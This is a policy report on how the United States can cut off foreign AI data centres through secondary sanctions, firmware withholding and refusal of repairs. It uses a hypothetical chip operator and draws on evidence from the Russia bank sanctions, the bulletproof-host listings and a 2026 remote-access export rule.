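# Secondary sanctions, firmware denial and spare-parts denial against AI computing in sanctioned and haven countries

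## How a data centre depends on foreign suppliers, and the three ways to cut it off

A government can act against a data centre outside its territory through the foreign companies that supply it, using secondary sanctions, firmware denial or spare-parts denial. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign persons for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the dealing has no other link to the state imposing them. In firmware denial, the chipmaker withholds or switches off the low-level software that its chips need to start and run. In spare-parts denial, also called maintenance denial, suppliers withhold repairs, parts, technicians and technical support. Governments have more experience of these tools with banks, telephone makers and airlines than with AI computing.

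The United States matters most here, because American companies design the leading AI chips and American banks handle much of the world's dollar business. Where an American company runs a data centre abroad, the US government can try to give it orders directly, though it would probably have to negotiate with the host country first. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, ranks this as perhaps the US government's second most far-reaching means of influencing foreign AI development, after export controls on chips. But data centres with no American operator account for 52% of the value of those reviewed, and the US government has to act on these through their suppliers.

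### An operator with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company (the operator) owns 10,000 Nvidia H100s, processors built for training and running AI models, installed eight to a server in 1,250 servers. The country where the servers are located will not enforce another state's rules. The operator rents 6,000 of the chips to a China-headquartered AI developer that US rules bar from buying them, and the other 4,000 to a hospital group, a university and some local software firms.

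This is a large site by the standards of US law. Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its operation rate multiplied by the operation's bit length. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence where a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. The Chinese developer's 6,000 chips come to eight times the threshold.

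The operator has already paid for the chips, and local power keeps them running. It still needs a good deal from abroad.

| Need | What happens without it | Tools that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Foreign customers cannot pay, and suppliers will not ship | Secondary sanctions |
| Customers | Chips stand idle and income falls | Secondary sanctions |
| Signed firmware and drivers | Old versions run on, with their faults and security holes | Firmware denial |
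| Enterprise software licences | Programs lose support, or stop, depending on their terms | Firmware denial, secondary sanctions |
| Replacement boards | Failed servers stay down or give up their parts to others | Maintenance denial, secondary sanctions |
| Network and cooling parts | One bad switch or pump can idle many sound chips | Maintenance denial, secondary sanctions |
| Technicians | Faults take longer to find and repair | Maintenance denial, secondary sanctions |

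Secondary sanctions appear in nearly every row because they apply to the supplier, whatever it sells. They are also a legal measure that a government imposes directly. Companies carry out firmware denial and maintenance denial, and a government usually has to get them to do so through export controls or by sanctioning the customer. Some supplies are much easier to replace than others. Many firms make pumps and cables, but only Nvidia can sign Nvidia's firmware.

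### Sanctions on persons

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American financial sanctions. Its primary sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the US, and US companies, including their foreign branches (OFAC, *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*, 2026). They can also apply to foreigners with only a slight connection to the US. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) gives the example of a payment that passes through a New York bank for currency exchange. A foreign company that causes a US bank to break the rules in this way also commits a violation. Liability is often strict, so OFAC can fine Americans who did not know they were breaking the rules. In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation under the emergency-powers act that is the legal basis for most sanctions programmes.

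OFAC's main step against the operator would be to designate it, which means adding it to the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Americans who hold the operator's property must then block it, so the operator keeps title but cannot move, sell or use the property. Any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more is also blocked, even if it is not listed, so the operator could not avoid the sanctions by setting up a new subsidiary. Americans, including Nvidia and any American software vendor, must also generally stop dealing with the operator, so designation denies it some firmware and maintenance without a separate order.

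Secondary sanctions can reach the operator's local bank or a Korean company that services its cooling plant. CNAS explains that no American link is necessary. Once the State Department or the Treasury finds that a foreign person has done something sanctionable, such as dealing with a party on the SDN List, it chooses from a "menu" of restrictions. The milder ones include refusing export licences or loans from American institutions. OFAC can also block the foreign person's own property, or cut off a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it makes dollar payments. The local bank must therefore choose between one customer and access to the dollar system, and most banks would readily give up the customer.

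Lawyers disagree about what counts as a secondary sanction, according to the Atlantic Council (2019), another think tank. This is partly because most American programmes have always let OFAC sanction foreigners for "material support" to a sanctioned person, so a supplier cannot be sure it is safe even under a programme that does not mention secondary sanctions. The Atlantic Council found reputable multinationals withdrawing from business to reduce their risk of such penalties, which can lead to over-compliance, or refusing lawful dealings.

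General licences, which are published permissions for a class of otherwise forbidden dealings, are meant to limit this. OFAC says foreigners do not generally risk sanctions for a transaction that an American could carry out without a specific licence. If OFAC issued a general licence for medical computing, the Korean firm could repair the servers the hospital uses, although its own lawyers or bank might still stop it.

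### Export controls on things

Export controls apply to the product itself, wherever it goes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a shipment needs a licence generally depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

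The regulations also apply outside the United States. BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* covers re-export from one foreign country to another and some transfers between companies inside a single country. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimum share of controlled American content and, under the "foreign direct product" rules, certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese factory produces can stay under US rules for its whole working life. Morrison Foerster reports that in January 2026 BIS settled for $1.5 million with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a restricted foundry.

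That foundry was on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with items subject to the EAR without a licence. If BIS added the operator, Nvidia would need permission to supply every replacement board. It could need permission for software too, since the regulations count software and technology as items. In December 2024 BIS clarified its controls on certain software keys, the codes that unlock a program for use, which is relevant to the enterprise licences in the table. BIS can list a company without proving an offence. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) warned that foreign companies doing AI-chip business in China could be put on the Entity List for supplying foreign-made items to certain users "even where no violation occurs".

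General Prohibition 10 matters most for repairs. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, use, store, finance, transport or "otherwise service" an item under the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No licence exception applies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the EAR definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A technician who has good reason to think that a server was smuggled therefore gains little legal protection by not asking.

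BIS has already applied this prohibition to Huawei's AI chips, though not to Nvidia's. In May 2025 it announced that it presumes Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of export controls. Anyone who uses or services them without authorisation therefore risks enforcement action, wherever the chips are.

The operator's legal position depends largely on how the 10,000 chips arrived. If smugglers brought them, General Prohibition 10 covers the operator, the bank that financed the purchase and anyone who repairs the boards, provided that they know about the smuggling. If the chips arrived lawfully, the prohibition does not apply until a violation takes place, but since November 2026 a violation can occur without anyone moving a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can require a new authorisation when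 the use of their computing power changes. On a plain reading, an operator that starts renting to the Chinese developer without a licence could make lawfully bought servers illegal to service.

People often use "secondary sanctions" to cover export controls too, because the United States uses both to penalise foreigners for what they do abroad. But secondary sanctions depend on the involvement of a sanctioned party, while export controls depend on the involvement of American parts or technology. If a Danish firm sells the operator pumps with no American parts or technology in them, export controls do not apply, but secondary sanctions can if the operator is under sanctions. The firm would then lose access to American markets, even though it had broken no rule that binds it. If a repairer in Singapore fits a smuggled Nvidia board for a customer who is not on any sanctions or export control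 list, secondary sanctions do not apply, but General Prohibition 10 applies in full. The repairer would have violated the EAR and could face a fine or prosecution.

In practice, export controls and secondary sanctions overlap, so the common name has some basis. Refusing export licences is one of the available sanctions, and putting a supplier on the Entity List when it has broken no rule works much like a secondary sanction. Either way, the penalty hurts in proportion to what the supplier has to lose in the United States, which may be very little for a local technician with no dollars and no travel plans.

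### Firmware, signatures and serial numbers

Firmware is the software that runs on the small controllers inside a device, beneath the operating system. An H100 contains several of these controllers, and they accept only code that Nvidia has digitally signed. Nvidia computes a short fingerprint of the firmware file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. The device checks the signature with the matching public key. The maker can permanently store the public key's hash in the chip to stop anyone from substituting a different key, as Nvidia does in the fuses of its BlueField network cards.

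Secure boot repeats this check at each stage of start-up. In Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and in the later Blackwell generation, a unit called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. It runs from read-only memory and sets up the chain of trust before any other firmware may run, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The GPU System Processor starts next, followed by a further security engine. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these chips, the system processor's start-up is triggered by Nvidia's driver, the program through which the server's operating system controls the chip, and driver releases typically include the firmware. A maker that withholds drivers therefore withholds firmware as well.

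Nvidia builds its DGX H100 and H200 servers to refuse unsigned or unverified firmware images, so the operator cannot write its own firmware or fix a fault in Nvidia's. But a signature shows who made a file and does not show who may use it. The chip checks the signature without contacting Nvidia, so a signed file that worked last year will normally work today. A copy obtained through a friendly company in another country should generally work too.

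To refuse one customer and serve the rest, the maker has to tell machines apart, usually by serial number. A support desk looks up the number, sees who bought the server, and refuses the repair or download. However, labels can be false, and a reseller can make the request in its own name. Newer equipment carries an identity that is harder to fake. In the switches of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Nvidia gives parts a private key held only by the part itself, with a certificate that traces back to the company, so the part can prove which device it is. The key alone can't switch anything off, but a maker would need something like it to address a command or permission to one particular chip.

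### Withholding updates and switching chips off

Update denial means withholding new firmware, drivers and security patches. If Nvidia stopped sending them, all 10,000 chips would still compute just as fast the next day. Problems would come later, as security holes stayed open, new AI software required drivers that the operator did not have, and the old drivers might not support replacement boards.

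Remote disabling makes a device stop or slow down, but only if somebody has already built in a channel for commands, a lock in the software or a permission that expires. Commands are the easiest to defeat, since an operator who expects one can disconnect the machines from the internet. Nvidia could also sign an update that cripples the chip, but the operator would have to install it. An expiring permission does not depend on a connection. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an unexpired, signed permission made for that chip.

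Most such designs are still only proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips and put hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip meters for counting operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with these meters would take another four years to become widespread enough to matter. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for control against a determined adversary. Update denial is the form of firmware denial that a government could realistically order today against the 10,000 chips in the example.

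Refusing to renew an enterprise software subscription is update denial if the program only loses support. If the program shuts down, the vendor has disabled it, and the operator's working chips may sit idle without the software that managed them.

### Sanctioned countries and haven countries

A sanctioned country, in the broad sense, is one against which another state maintains financial sanctions or special export restrictions. A country can be under one without the other. OFAC forbids dealings with some whole countries, such as Cuba and North Korea, but many of its programmes named after a country apply only to listed persons. For AI chips, the relevant list is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, to which the November 2026 rule adds Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Iran and North Korea among the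 D:5 countries, as well as Haiti and the Central African Republic.

A haven country supplies computing to customers who cannot lawfully obtain it elsewhere, or hosts companies that do. Critics use the term, and the countries it describes may reject it. In June 2025 The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* made the case against Malaysia: its operators could in principle rent to almost any client, and Chinese firms were carrying training data there on hard drives. A month later Malaysia began to require permits for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* argues that many governments in the region are willing to trace owners and monitor use but lack the expertise. Both accounts can be right, because the permits cover moving chips but not renting them out.

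Host countries can also point to earlier US guidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls that BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the customer, so the service fell outside the EAR. A government that allowed such rentals before November 2026 could reasonably say that the United States had not clearly forbidden them. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered the practice, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. Even so, Commerce has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and Entity Listings.

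### Four questions for every case

All three methods depend on someone to close an account, withhold a firmware file or refuse a repair, so it matters who that is and what consequences they fear. Sanctions on a data centre's operator bind Nvidia directly, but they influence the operator's local bank only through the threat of a penalty.

Secondary sanctions can act quickly, since a bank can close an account in a day. Spare-parts denial is more gradual. Without spare boards, a data centre loses capacity server by server, at a rate that depends on how often the hardware fails and how many spares the operator has stockpiled.

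The operator of a targeted data centre might get round these measures by taking payment in another currency, copying signed firmware from a company in good standing, buying second-hand boards, or stripping some servers for parts to keep others running. Each workaround makes the data centre more expensive or harder to run. A measure that achieves only this may still be worth using, depending on what the government wanted from it.

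Cutting off a data centre can also hurt its other customers. The hospital group rents from the same operator as the Chinese developer, pays into the same account and depends on the same cooling. If the bank closes that account, the hospital group may well lose its computing first, because the developer has more money to spend on finding another way to pay.

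## Financial sanctions on foreign banks and hosting companies

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the US Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the dollar for serving Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, China and the Gulf became wary of Russian payments within weeks, although the Treasury had not yet punished any of them. A government that wanted banks to drop the operator of the 10,000 chips would probably start with a similar order.

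### What the order threatened

The United States and its allies had by then imposed thousands of sanctions on Russia. According to Moneyness (2024), a blog about payments, primary sanctions are weak because a Turkish bank or trader can replace the American firms that leave, and may even reroute the same American goods. The order extended the prohibition to these replacements.

The White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023) gives the Treasury two grounds for acting against a foreign financial institution. The first is conducting a "significant" transaction for anyone the US has listed for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. The second is conducting a significant transaction, or providing any service, involving Russia's military-industrial base. This second ground includes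 helping to sell Russia certain listed goods. The term "financial institution" covers insurers, money-transfer firms, brokers and dealers in precious metals, but not hosting companies.

The Treasury can then ban or restrict the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, or block all the bank's property there. It need not warn the bank first, because a bank with notice could move its money out in moments. An existing contract with a Russian customer is no defence.

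Many sanctions apply only to firms that act knowingly, but this order also covers firms that act unknowingly, as Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in *Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*. It is therefore stricter than General Prohibition 10, which applies to a repairer only if it knows of a violation or has good reason to suspect one.

On 12 June 2024 OFAC widened the threat of secondary sanctions by redefining Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under the main Russia sanctions order of 2021, whatever their business. A foreign bank could now risk sanctions by handling a payment for a blocked Russian bank, even if the payment was for harmless goods. In its advisory to foreign banks, OFAC (2024) kept exceptions for food, agriculture, medicine, energy and telecommunications. It suggested that banks send questionnaires to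 customers, obtain written assurances from the riskier ones, and restrict or close the accounts of those who did not answer.

OFAC also described the kinds of bank that worried it, including medium-sized banks that seek out Russian business after their competitors have given it up. If OFAC made a similar rule for data centres, a local bank that took on the operator's account after larger banks had dropped it would fit that description fairly well.

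### Why banks obeyed before anyone was punished

Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, told Reuters in February 2024 that chief executives of large banks had asked for meetings to find out how to keep their access to the dollar. He said their Russian business "pales in comparison" with their dollar business.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let B be what a bank earns from its Russian customers, D what it earns from business that needs the dollar, and p the chance that keeping those customers costs it D. The bank does better to drop them whenever

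p × D > B.

If a hypothetical bank earns $2 million from Russia and $200 million from dollar business, any chance above 1% of losing the dollar business is enough to make dropping Russia the better choice. The Treasury does not have to punish many banks, or any, as long as they think it might. A real board would probably be more cautious than this calculation implies, since losing its dollar accounts could put the bank out of business.

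The sanctions do not require a bank to have known what it was handling, so a bank that checks its customers carefully can reduce p but cannot bring it to zero. It can still be wrong about one of them. Checks also cost money, and on a small account they can cost more than the account earns. It is therefore often cheapest for a bank to refuse all Russian payments, including lawful ones.

The same calculation shows which banks will not obey. If a small bank near the Chinese border earns $2 million from Russian trade and only $1 million from dollar business, it would earn more by keeping its Russian customers, even if it were certain to lose its correspondent accounts. It could still fear having its property blocked or being punished by its own regulator.

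The Treasury worked to keep p high. The Bell's *Secondary sanctions & Russia's falling imports* reports that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spent months warning governments and banks from China to Germany before the US had sanctioned any bank under the order. Fines seem to matter less. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* notes that US investigations of banks can take years, and describes the power to cut a bank off from the dollar as the far greater threat.

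### Payments and trade in 2024

The order's effect appeared first in payments, including those for oil, which it did not target. In February 2024 a source at a Russian oil major said that exporters had received no payments from Turkey for two to three weeks, according to 1lurer.am (2024). Oil shipments continued while buyers changed the method of payment or postponed it.

That month, Adeyemo said Treasury data showed that Russia's financial flows with Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan had fallen markedly. Trade statistics are better evidence, because he gave no figures in the interview and had an interest in reporting success.

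Turkish exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Turkish exports of goods with military uses to Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia combined fell by 40%, to $93 million, so exporters had not made up for the fall by sending these goods through Russia's neighbours.

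Russian customs figures show a smaller effect on the country's trade as a whole. Imports in the first four months of 2024 were 9.1% lower in dollars than a year earlier, according to The Bell's *U.S. secondary sanctions menace Russian economy*. Chemical imports fell by 19.8% and metals by 11.6%, but engineering products, the group closest to what Washington wanted to stop, fell by only 4.2%. The Bell attributes the overall fall to the threat of secondary sanctions. That is plausible, but a year-on-year comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as Russia's very high interest rates.

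China mattered most because it supplied about 40% of Russia's imports. *Russia's weak spot*, a September 2024 analysis by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński for the Polish think tank OSW, compares monthly Chinese customs data with the year before. Exports to Russia fell by double-digit percentages in March and April, and sales of large trucks, excavators, lathes and machining centres may have fallen too. By August, however, total Chinese exports to Russia were 10% higher than a year earlier.

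The threat of 2024 seems to have disrupted Chinese trade more than the SWIFT bans of 2022 did, though only for a couple of months. In 2022 Western governments barred several Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Jiao estimates that after the first round of bans EU exports to Russia fell by 24.0%, on top of the effect of export controls, while Chinese exports fell by only 4.59%. The comparison with 2024 is loose because the methods differ.

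The sharpest single rise and fall was in India's sales to Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), from Ukraine's KSE Institute, follows 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russian weapons. It adds up the figures that Russia's trading partners report, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of one group of these goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September.

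In July, between the two high readings, Adeyemo reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members about such trade. The researchers treat the collapse as a sign of the threat's power, though they allow that India and Russia were also trying to balance their trade. The letter is a reasonable explanation. If it caused the collapse, the threat took about two months to work, and orders already on their way may explain the August peak.

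Nobody can measure the effect in the Gulf the same way, because the UAE does not report exports by product. An earlier KSE investigation estimated the UAE's share of Russia's critical imports at about 5% in 2023. The evidence for a later effect comes from payments. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński report that in late August 2024 UAE banks were rejecting payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian.

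Prices offer another test, since sellers who take more risk should charge more. In a later edition of the same tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) divided what Russia pays China for each critical good by what China's other customers pay. They capped extreme prices and averaged the results by quantity. They found no immediate rise in this ratio after the order. By 2025 Russia was paying about four times what other buyers paid (a premium of about 300%), but the premium had grown along with Russia's dependence on China. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, and they warn that such results depend heavily on method.

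### How the money got through

China's big banks kept restricting Russian payments after trade recovered. Soon after the US widened its sanctions in June, Bank of China's Russian subsidiary stopped taking payments from sanctioned Russian lenders, even in yuan, as bne IntelliNews' *US “strangulation” sanctions on banks causing rising panic in Russia’s CBR* describes. By mid-2024 Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian payments in yuan, according to Russian state-controlled media cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*.

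An 80% refusal rate can be consistent with rising exports because an importer whose payment is returned can try again through another bank. A single purchase might therefore produce several refusals before the seller gets paid, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how many purchases failed.

Some of the money went through small banks near the border. *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (The Moscow Times, 2024) cites a Reuters report that Russia and China set up this channel after President Putin visited Beijing in May 2024. These banks had little to lose because they had few links to the international financial system. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński point out that they also lacked the staff and systems to handle trade on the scale of the big banks.

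Russian companies also opened subsidiaries with bank accounts in other countries, or paid through intermediaries with no formal connection to Russia. Some used platforms that matched them with exporters who already held "clean" yuan in China. Others paid in cash, cryptocurrency or gold, and a few tried barter. These workarounds made imports more expensive and slower to arrive.

Large companies coped best because they had the lawyers and accountants to keep finding new payment routes. By September 2024 Chinese state banks had reportedly stopped payments "en masse", but bankers said payments still went through smoothly in areas the Russian and Chinese governments considered priorities. The disruption mainly hurt smaller businesses and sellers of consumer goods, according to The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024).

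Payment problems between Russia and China continued after 2024. Ribakova (2025) said in congressional testimony that the US threat of secondary sanctions had significantly hindered trade between the two countries and their work on linking payment systems. Ma found in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* that Chinese banks were still tightening their checks and routing payments through intermediaries, even though the two countries had largely stopped using the dollar with each other. Changing the currency does not remove the threat, because a bank can lose its dollar accounts over a payment in yuan.

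*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) finds a similar pattern in data on banks' correspondent relationships. Sanctioned banks often kept their access to the international system, but through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. Each extra bank can charge a fee, ask questions or drop out.

This suggests that a Chinese AI developer renting from the data centre in the example would find a way to pay its rent, late and at extra cost, if Beijing regarded it as a priority. A local software firm renting a few dozen chips from the same operator might be unable to pay.

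### The few banks that governments listed

OFAC has rarely carried out the threat. UK Defence Journal's *Western sanctions credibility damaged, expert warns* identifies Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan as the only bank listed under these powers. OFAC sanctioned it in January 2025, saying it had worked with a blocked Russian bank to evade sanctions. One analyst had told The Bell that Kyrgyzstan was not afraid of secondary sanctions on its businesses or banks.

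The expert interviewed by UK Defence Journal argued that governments had damaged the credibility of sanctions by using these powers so slowly and so seldom. He added that a government removes the threat when it says openly that it plans no new sanctions. In the formula, this lowers p. But the small number of listings does not prove that the threat failed, since a perfectly effective threat would lead to no listings. OFAC's decision to list a small Kyrgyz bank and leave China's large banks alone is more telling. Cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar would disrupt a great deal of American trade, as the banks presumably know.

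On 18 July 2025, in its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia, the European Union listed Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, both based in towns in north-eastern China on the Russian border. The listing forbade EU companies and banks to deal with them. Both banks probably did little business in Europe, so their direct loss must have been small.

China replied on 13 August by forbidding organisations and individuals in China to deal with two Lithuanian banks, UAB Urbo Bankas and AB Mano Bankas. These banks were also small, so the reply did the EU little harm, but it showed that a government can respond to a listing with similar restrictions. A country that hosts a sanctioned data centre might do the same if it has a market that foreign companies value.

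A host country can also order its companies to ignore foreign sanctions. The EU has a law for this purpose, the blocking statute, which KSE (2025) says is supposed to protect European companies from secondary sanctions. But the statute cannot make the United States keep its market open, so a company that obeys it can still lose its American business.

On 1 May 2026 the White House applied the same method to Cuba with Executive Order 14404. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* treats the order as an extension of the Russian model and counts 55 entities and individuals listed in the following months. A similar order for banks that serve foreign data centres would not be difficult to draft, but it would be harder to enforce against a bank in a friendly country.

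### Hosting companies that sheltered criminals

OFAC has also sanctioned companies that rent out servers, including three Russian "bulletproof" hosts in 2025. Such hosts are called bulletproof because they ignore complaints and police requests about what their customers do. Unlike the order on banks, these sanctions apply to the operator itself.

On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which had leased internet addresses to users of the LockBit ransomware. OFAC also listed two of its Russian administrators, and Britain listed a front company, XHOST. The American listing blocked any Zservers property that was in the United States or held by Americans, and barred Americans from dealing with the company. The listing itself did not shut down any servers, but Dutch police took 127 of the company's machines offline that same week by seizing them in Amsterdam,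 where they had jurisdiction.

OFAC next sanctioned Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025, along with a British affiliate, two Russian subsidiaries, four of the people who ran the group and a cryptocurrency address it used to take payments. Aeza's customers had included the operators of Meduza and Lumma, two programs that steal passwords. All those listed came under the same prohibitions as Zservers.

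Aeza kept operating. On 20 July the security firm Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses move to a network registered to Hypercore, a British company. OFAC later said that Aeza's leaders had begun rebranding to hide their connection to the infrastructure, and had also used a company in Serbia and another in Uzbekistan. On 19 November OFAC listed all three companies, along with Aeza's new director and a man who had helped set up new companies and payment methods.

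The move took less than three weeks, and OFAC took about four more months to respond. The Silent Push data does not show that any machines moved. A host can announce the same addresses from a differently named network by changing some registry and routing records, without moving its servers. OFAC's 50% ownership rule does not help much against this, because suppliers first have to find out who owns the new company.

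On the same day in November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host, which had served LockBit and other ransomware groups. OFAC also listed its leaders, a sister company called ML Cloud and two subsidiaries, one of which was Data Center Kirishi. In this case, the sanctions therefore covered a data-centre company as well as the hosting business. But the facility was in Russia, where the government had no reason to enforce the sanctions.

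### Moving a data centre full of scarce chips

The owner of the 10,000 H100s could copy part of what Aeza did within a few weeks. He could register a new company, transfer the rental contracts to it and change the network name. The customers might hardly notice, and a local bank that wanted to keep the account might accept the new name without many questions.

Moving the AI chips to another country would be much harder than moving a bulletproof host, which can rent ordinary servers elsewhere if police seize the ones it uses. The operator would have to ship 1,250 specialised servers, find a building with enough power and cooling, and reconnect them all. US export rules might forbid the shipment, and a carrier or customs office could stop it. An operator who left the chips behind would have trouble buying replacements.

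The operator may not need to move his servers, however, because the host country in the example does not enforce foreign sanctions and nobody will seize them. The danger is that suppliers will recognise the site under its new name. He needs years of deliveries and repairs from them, unlike Aeza's customers, who needed only a working address. A large data centre is also hard to disguise, because it occupies the same building, draws the same power and sends in boards with the same serial numbers for repair. A cooling contractor who has visited before will know who owns it.

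The record of the three hosts is therefore better evidence of how easily a company can change its name than of how long a sanctioned AI data centre would last. It suggests that a government should track the building and the hardware's serial numbers, and be ready to add a new company to the sanctions list within days.

### Refusals that went further than the rules

The pressure on banks harmed many people the United States did not intend to punish. Banks refused payments from importers of clothing, cars and Indian steel as well as importers of electronics. OFAC had exempted energy, but Turkish buyers still struggled to pay for oil. This over-compliance results from each bank weighing its profit from a payment against the risk of sanctions.

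Entire banking systems can suffer in this way. Matvos and Neiman found that in countries where sanctions had expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost connections to Western networks and turned towards alternatives such as the yuan. The study found strong evidence that foreign banks pull back from the whole country, which makes sanctions more powerful but less precise. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study contrasts this with the possibility that customers of a sanctioned bank move to an unsanctioned one, which would weaken the sanctions.

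Exemptions only partly solve the problem. OFAC's general licence for Russia covers medicines and medical devices, including replacement parts and software updates. A similar licence would cover the scanners of the hospital group in the example, but not the rented servers that analyse the scans, unless OFAC added them. Even then, the operator's suppliers might refuse to supply it. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), a study of how network companies applied sanctions, notes that exemptions often fail because companies restrict more than the sanctions require, and that companies regularly keep restrictions in place after a government has lifted the sanctions.

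On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, in the same package as the two Chinese banks. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including the company's email. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products it had fully paid for, based on a one-sided reading of EU sanctions, and that neither American nor Indian law required this.

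Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. It said that it was committed to its customers in India and elsewhere, and that it was in discussions with the EU about keeping Nayara's service going. It did not publicly explain why it had thought the suspension necessary or what had changed. The suspension may have been over-compliance, but EU sanctions do bind Microsoft's large European subsidiaries, which may have helped supply the service. Either way, a refiner with about 8% of India's refining capacity lost its email for roughly a week because of a measure that India did not recognise.

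Microsoft could suspend these services quickly because it runs them on its own computers. Closing an account could not have stopped Nayara's pumps or a chip in Nayara's own server room. A data centre is similarly exposed if it manages its chips through a supplier's cloud service, but much less so if it runs its own management software.

The best-known and most disputed case of this kind is that of Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Khan, but not the court itself, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked.

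Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from Microsoft's services. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in both Khan lost his Microsoft email, and Microsoft's denial concerns the court as a whole. Neither makes clear who disconnected him, or whether Microsoft had told the court that it would lose more services if it didn't disconnect him.

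In October 2025, without waiting for an answer, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government.

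## The November 2026 US rule on overseas data centres

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world rents large amounts of American AI computing to Chinese companies. The government used export controls rather than threatening data-centre operators with sanctions, as it had threatened banks that served Russia. An operator in Malaysia or Brazil therefore comes under the rule because of the chips it owns.

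The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it binds companies immediately while the bureau collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the government's term.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

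BIS wrote its export controls for goods, software and technology that pass from one place or person to another. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends data to the chip over a network and gets back the results. For this reason, BIS earlier advised that such rentals fell outside the EAR.

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review, the rule did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it, so renting appeared to remain lawful.

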